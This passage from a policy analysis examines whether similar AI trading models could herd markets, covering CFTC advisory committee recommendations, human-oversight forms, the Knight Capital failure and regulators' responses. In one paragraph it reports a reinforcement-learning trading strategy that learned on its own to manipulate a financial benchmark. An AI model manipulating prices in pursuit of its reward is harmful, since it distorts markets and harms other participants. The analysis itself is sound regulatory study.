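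The false comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly tested whether models obey misleading instructions. Real traders would rarely face eight sources that all made the same error. The simulation used only three runs per condition and left out borrowing and margin calls, which could have made the damage worse. The experiment shows that similar AI traders can push a market away from its proper price when they share bad information and improve prices when their information is good.

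### Use and concentration in finance

How much these results matter depends on how many firms let similar models trade. Official figures do not show this, or how much trading depends on any one model. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Derivatives Markets* (2025), 99% of leading financial firms in derivatives markets reported in 2023 that they had deployed AI in some capacity. In a broader survey in 2024, 89% of financial firms were using generative AI, mainly for internal work. Most firms with predictive AI used it for risk management, fraud detection, operations and compliance.

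The evidence that firms rely on outside suppliers is better. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2024 survey in which 94% of firms expected to use more AI from third parties over the next year. At the CFTC committee's AI Day in May 2024, Treasury officials said that financial firms were cautious about generative AI, and that smaller firms relied heavily on vendors' data while larger ones also used their own. The officials' slides, in the CFTC's *AI Day* (2024), were about cybersecurity and fraud, but if trading follows the same pattern, shared data will be most common among smaller firms, whose individual orders move prices least.

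Official bodies have mostly described what could go wrong. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, said in 2024 that widespread AI use could make firms' models more alike and markets more correlated. According to the law firm Orrick's *GAO report focuses on AI use in financial services*, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), warned in May 2025 of systemic risk if too many institutions rely on similar models or suppliers. In a November 2025 speech, a Federal Reserve official described generative AI in trading as a longer-term issue that could both increase and decrease stability. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has warned that AI agents could "amplify volatility in stress", according to an interviewee in Fast Company Middle East.

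In January 2023 hackers breached ION Cleared Derivatives, which provides back-office services to many futures brokers, and the disruption spread across markets. The Congressional Research Service uses this case to illustrate concentration risk, which arises when many firms depend on the same supplier. It gives no example of similar AI models disrupting derivatives markets by trading alike.

The briefing attributes herding to the same causes as the CFTC's committee did, and describes the danger as greatest when prices are volatile. It also cites a letter to the CFTC on how AI that reads the mood of social media could distort commodity prices. The effect would grow if many firms used similar programs or followed the same accounts.

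The briefing appears to misattribute a warning that language models' adherence to programmed strategies, even flawed ones, could amplify volatility and lead to widespread correlated trading. It credits the warning to "the CFTC study", meaning the advisory committee's report, but the CFTC's own summary of the committee's findings doesn't include it. The wording closely follows the conclusion of Lopez-Lira's paper, which came out a year after the report and three months before the briefing. The committee did warn that similar AI tools could lead to correlated trading, but the remark about language models following flawed strategies almost certainly comes from Lopez-Lira.

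### Objections from Peirce and the industry

Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, thinks regulators have been too quick to act on fears about AI. In *Artificial Fears and Human Intelligence*, her opening remarks at an SEC discussion in March 2025, Peirce (2025) said the agency "fell victim to the sensationalism" around AI when it tried to regulate how brokers and advisers use predictive data analytics. She accepted that AI could pose risks to investors and markets. But she wanted the SEC to understand a particular problem thoroughly, and why it needed a regulatory solution, before acting, rather than adopt "a grand regulatory solution to respond to imprecise AI fears".

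Peirce's speech criticised a proposal on conflicts of interest, so it was not a direct reply to the herding argument. Her standard still applies to that argument, and the evidence so far does not meet it, because nobody has shown AI models herding in a live market. Supporters of Goldsmith Romero's view can answer that the concern is now precise enough to test. Regulators could estimate how closely different firms' orders move together after allowing for real changes in value, provided they knew which models and data the firms used. The CFTC's committee said it lacked this kind of information. By Peirce's standard, there is a good case for collecting it before writing rules about herding.

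Peirce also said her approach matches how the SEC regulates people, who can cause trouble too. That comparison is weaker for herding, because two firms can run the same model at once but cannot employ the same trader at once.

The CFTC heard similar objections after it asked for public comments on AI in January 2024. Powell (2024) reported in *Groups press CFTC on risks of AI in financial markets* that the futures industry group FIA, the securities industry group SIFMA and the US Chamber of Commerce urged restraint and said financial markets had been using AI for some time. The Congressional Research Service describes a joint industry letter that asked the CFTC to focus on specific uses that may cause problems rather than on types of AI technology.

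Better Markets, by contrast, warned that the dominance of a few AI companies could increase herding, and called for "strong, targeted rules". Its letter adds little independent support to the committee's report, because the group's director of derivatives policy helped write the report. The same is true of the letter from the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP), which also had a member on the subcommittee. IATP (2024) told the CFTC that part of its letter summarised material that the report had left out or cut down.

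The experiments partly support the industry groups. Lopez-Lira's agents all ran on one model and still traded differently, so a rule that treated every firm using GPT-4o as the same risk would miss differences in how they trade. But reviewing each use on its own would leave the gap that Gensler saw in model risk guidance. Ten well-tested trading systems that read the same news service could all sell on the same false report. To find that weakness, a regulator would have to look at what the firms share as well as how each one uses AI.

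## The safeguards she urged, including human oversight

Most of the safeguards Goldsmith Romero urged apply to individual firms. They cover who decides to use an AI system, how the firm tests it and who monitors it afterwards. They could help protect against faulty software and careless deployment, but herding is harder to address this way because it can arise even when each firm follows good practice.

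### What she asked of firms and regulators

In January 2024, Goldsmith Romero suggested that regulators consider governance requirements for whoever decides to deploy AI in financial markets. In her farewell talk in May 2025, according to the Brookings Institution transcript, she gave examples of what a firm would have to settle: whether it had a risk committee, whether executives took part, who decided how much risk to accept, and who made sure the AI was still used responsibly. She did not say which of these people should answer to the CFTC if the system failed.

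In January 2024, Goldsmith Romero argued that accountability requires transparency rather than a "black box", a system whose workings nobody can inspect. She wanted transparency when a firm designs and first deploys an AI system, and afterwards, so that people could spot bad results before they did harm. In *Remarks of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero* (2023), a speech to consumer groups two months earlier, she also called for explainable, auditable algorithms and for strong governance where firms use AI for trading, settlement, margin calls or collateral.

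By December 2024, Goldsmith Romero was listing her priorities as governance, expertise, training, testing and the role of humans. Firms had agreed with her that properties of responsible AI such as robustness and explainability were important, but she said firms might have difficulty achieving them in practice. She did not specify what the training should cover or what the tests should detect.

She looked to the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for more detailed standards. The framework calls for an organisation to set up governance first, then to map, measure and manage the risks of its AI. In January 2024 she asked her subcommittee to consider whether the CFTC should impose such practices on the firms it regulates. In her farewell talk she said the framework had "some 67 or some number of very specific requirements". But the framework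 is voluntary, so these would bind firms only if a regulator adopted them.

In the 2023 speech she also called it essential that regulators learn to understand AI and monitor how financial firms use it. She urged agencies to coordinate because the technology was changing fast. Many firms are registered with both the CFTC and the SEC, which is another reason to coordinate.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

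Goldsmith Romero also wanted regulators to consider closing the loophole that Michael Wellman saw in manipulation laws based on human intent. In January 2024, Wellman showed the CFTC committee a trading strategy that had learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, although he had not directed it to. He had trained it by deep reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. The committee's report describes the example.

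Goldsmith Romero pointed to a bill by Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy that would give the SEC authority to address the problem of intent and provide for triple damages. She said the CFTC might need comparable authority and urged the subcommittee to take up the issue. None of the subcommittee's five recommendations mentions intent, though one, a search for gaps in existing rules, could cover it.

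Closing this gap would do little about herding, because a regulator would still have to show that someone's trades manipulated the price. In a herd, each firm may be selling only because its model predicts that prices will fall.

### The committee's five recommendations

The committee recommended that the CFTC:

1. hold a public roundtable and have its staff ask firms which types of AI they use and for what;
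2. consider adopting a risk management framework for AI in its markets, based on NIST's;
3. list the existing rules that bear on AI and look for gaps;
4. align its AI policies with those of the SEC, the Treasury and other agencies;
5. take part in wider discussions about AI and build up its own technical expertise.

Only the second and third recommendations might lead to new rules. The committee thought that existing rules probably covered many of the risks. Futures brokers, for example, must have policies on the use, supervision, testing and inspection of automated trading programs. Exchanges and clearinghouses must have controls that protect the reliability of their automated systems.

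The committee advised against adding AI to the list of risks that firms must manage, at least at first. Overseeing AI takes people from many departments, including the business side, which might try to override the firm's independent risk managers. Firms also differ widely in their capacity and have less bargaining power than the large technology companies that supply their models. The committee therefore wanted the CFTC to consult firms and develop governance standards before setting specific requirements.

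Goldsmith Romero accepted this approach. MeriTalk reported that she recalled the experts telling her "we don't want to step on the evolution of AI". This order of work was reasonable for an agency that did not know which firms used which models, but it also meant that any rule aimed at herding would be years away.

### Forms and limits of human oversight

Goldsmith Romero singled out parts of the report, including the role of humans. The CFTC committee distinguished several forms of oversight.

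| Form | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Takes an active, real-time part in decisions |
| Human on the loop | Oversees the AI but takes no real-time part in decisions |
| Human over the loop | Signs off on the AI's decisions |
| Human out of the loop | Takes no part while the system runs (the committee gives no exact definition) |

The report doesn't clearly separate these kinds of oversight. Elsewhere it describes a human in the loop as someone who approves the AI's output, which is hard to tell apart from signing off on its decisions. It says the choice among them should depend mainly on how serious a mistake would be and how complex the decision is.

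The committee acknowledged that human oversight has limits. High-frequency systems trade within thousandths or millionths of a second, too fast for anyone to approve each order. Other systems produce more output than a firm could hire people to check. Human overseers have a poor record because they may lack competence, have harmful incentives, or become tired or bored. Oversight also takes time and money. If an AI system were better at trading than people, its overseers might block good trades that looked like mistakes.

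Even so, the committee said that a human in the loop should ideally be best practice for all high-frequency trading. It suggested that a system alert a supervisor when it reaches a set threshold, and go no further unless the supervisor overrides the limit. This avoids the problem of speed, because the system trades freely below the threshold and stops automatically at it. The other problems remain, since a supervisor may still approve a bad trade when tired or refuse a good one out of caution. The committee did not say whether the threshold should apply to orders, positions or losses, or how high it should be.

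### What went wrong at Knight Capital

The committee's main example was Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight installed new code in late July 2012 on the servers that sent customers' orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag, or software switch, that had once turned Power Peg on. Knight had also moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and had not retested the function.

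On 1 August, customers' orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and set off the old code. Without its counter, the code went on sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, 212 small orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by over 10%.

The committee wrote that the algorithm mistakenly placed about $7 billion in orders and that Knight lost $460 million. The loss agrees with the SEC order, which puts it at over $460 million, but the $7 billion looks like a slip. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion of unintended short positions, which are shares it had sold without owning them. Together these come to $6.65 billion, which the committee seems to have rounded up and called orders.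 The orders that produced these positions may have been worth more.

The committee thought Knight might have survived with better procedures and a human in the loop to reject the strange trades. But people at Knight had several chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg. These were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, which Knight had not connected to anything that would stop orders. The monitoring tool relied entirely on people, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

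At the average pace of that morning, Knight's positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. The case is therefore better evidence for an automatic stop than for more monitoring. The committee's threshold would be such a stop if it worked without waiting for a person to react.

Knight's failure also gives some support to the committee's reliance on existing rules. The SEC already required brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above set capital limits. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle charges that it had broken this rule, in the first such case. However, the committee acknowledged that the software was not AI, and the trouble came from one firm, so the case has no bearing on whether human oversight would prevent herding.

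### Testing the safeguards against herding

Suppose, for example, that 100 firms use similar models, and each has a threshold of $50 million. If every model sells $40 million of the same futures contract, the firms sell $4 billion in total, roughly the size of the order at the centre of the 2010 flash crash, and no supervisor receives an alert. A single firm trying to sell that much would have to stop after the first $50 million.

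A lower threshold would be of limited help. If it were $30 million, all 100 firms would stop, but only after selling a total of $3 billion. Each supervisor would then see one fairly ordinary order and have no way of knowing about the other 99. If the supervisors blocked half of the remaining sales at random, they would halve the remaining pressure on prices, but only by halving the trading. To do better, they would have to recognise the mistake the models shared, which is less likely if they read the same news as the models or rely on the models' explanations. Thresholds could also make a fall worse if they stopped firms that were buying.

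Most of the other safeguards have the same weakness. An accountable executive can answer for a firm's own trades but does not control its rivals'. Testing covers one firm at a time, which is the gap Gensler saw in model risk guidance. Firms could test how their systems would behave if many rivals sold at once, but Goldsmith Romero did not ask for that. The NIST framework could improve each firm's controls, but if every firm followed it in the same way, it might add slightly to the "convergence of industry practices" that the committee itself listed as a risk.

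Governance of margin calls is more promising, because one clearinghouse serves many traders. If its AI wrongly raised collateral requirements, a person who caught the error could prevent forced selling across the market. Transparency could help too, but only if regulators compared what different firms told them. The committee's first recommendation is that the CFTC ask about types of AI and their uses. To measure the risk of herding, the CFTC would also need to ask who supplies the models and data.

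### Tools for the whole market

Some tools do not depend on any one firm noticing a problem.

| Tool | Use against herding | Did Goldsmith Romero propose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange circuit breakers | Halt trading after a large price move, however many firms caused it | Not in her main statements on AI |
| Monitoring of shared models and suppliers | Could reveal dependence before a crisis | In part: she wanted regulators to monitor how firms use AI |
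| Rules on suppliers' cyber risk | Little, since they deal with attacks and failures | Yes |

Circuit breakers would halt trading if the 100 sellers in the example moved the price far enough. A halt gives buyers time to return and people time to look for a mistake. But it comes only after prices have moved, and it does not cancel the margin calls that may be forcing traders to sell. The CFTC committee mentioned circuit breakers only in its table of risks and made no recommendation about them.

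Monitoring suppliers would allow regulators to act earlier. The committee said that firms' governance standards should address "concentrated reliance on outside service providers", but its examples were disruption at an important AI company and a lack of transparency. It added that such companies would probably be outside the CFTC's jurisdiction. The CFTC could still ask the firms it regulates which suppliers they use and compare the answers.

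Goldsmith Romero came closest to a rule on shared suppliers in her work on cybersecurity. After the attack on ION, she led the drafting of a rule on operational resilience for swap dealers and futures brokers, which covered cyber risk from outside service providers. All five commissioners voted to propose it, but they had not finalized it by the time she left.

### What the CFTC did

In January 2024, before the committee finished its report, CFTC staff asked the public how to define AI, how firms were using it and what risks it posed, such as manipulation, fraud and bias.

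At the committee's meeting that May, Commissioner Caroline Pham favoured building on existing controls. Pham (2024), in *Opening Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham before the Technology Advisory Committee*, called model risk management "key for AI risk governance". She suggested looking at how firms already control algorithmic trading as one way to find suitable safeguards for AI in trading. Knight shows the value of such controls when firms have them. But controls on one firm's orders would miss the 100 sellers, as would the committee's threshold.

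The CFTC's staff advisory of 5 December 2024 also relied on existing obligations. Johnson (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Future-Proofing Financial Markets*, explained that staff were reminding firms that their duties are "technology neutral", so they apply whatever technology a firm uses. Johnson supported the advisory but wanted the CFTC to go further, with a task force on AI fraud, heavier penalties for misusing AI, a joint task force with other regulators and more information about firms' use of AI. Of these measures, gathering more information would do most to show whether firms depend on the same models.

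Five days later, Goldsmith Romero said the CFTC was carrying out some of the committee's recommendations, without saying which. When she left in May 2025, the Commission was about to shrink to a single member, which she expected to make rulemaking harder.

In September 2026 the CFTC (2026) announced the Frontier Forum, a series of public roundtables on new financial technology. The series resembles the committee's first recommendation, made more than two years earlier. *CFTC to debate AI 'Super Intelligence,' agentic finance* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that the first forum, on 28 October, was to cover "Super Intelligence" and agentic finance, in which AI agents carry out transactions for their users. *CFTC Innovation Task Force Unveils Agenda for Inaugural Frontier Forum* (2026) lists among the forum's subjects the effect of this technology on US markets and the CFTC's role in protecting market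 participants from new risks.

EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) reported that one panel would discuss whether and how CFTC rules should apply when autonomous agents trade for others. The 2024 advisory said that firms' duties apply whatever technology they use, but that principle does not settle how to apply those duties when software makes the decisions.

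Michael Selig, the CFTC's chairman, promised a "grounded" approach, mindful of the risks, and asked the industry for its views, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. The agency was also developing its own AI to police markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. A system that examined many firms' orders together could look for correlated trading as well as fraud.

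At the forum, Selig used the example of a refrigerator that earns cryptocurrency income to show how programs might hold assets and trade for their owners. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reported that he asked who is accountable for what such programs do. In January 2024, Goldsmith Romero had urged regulators to settle that question.
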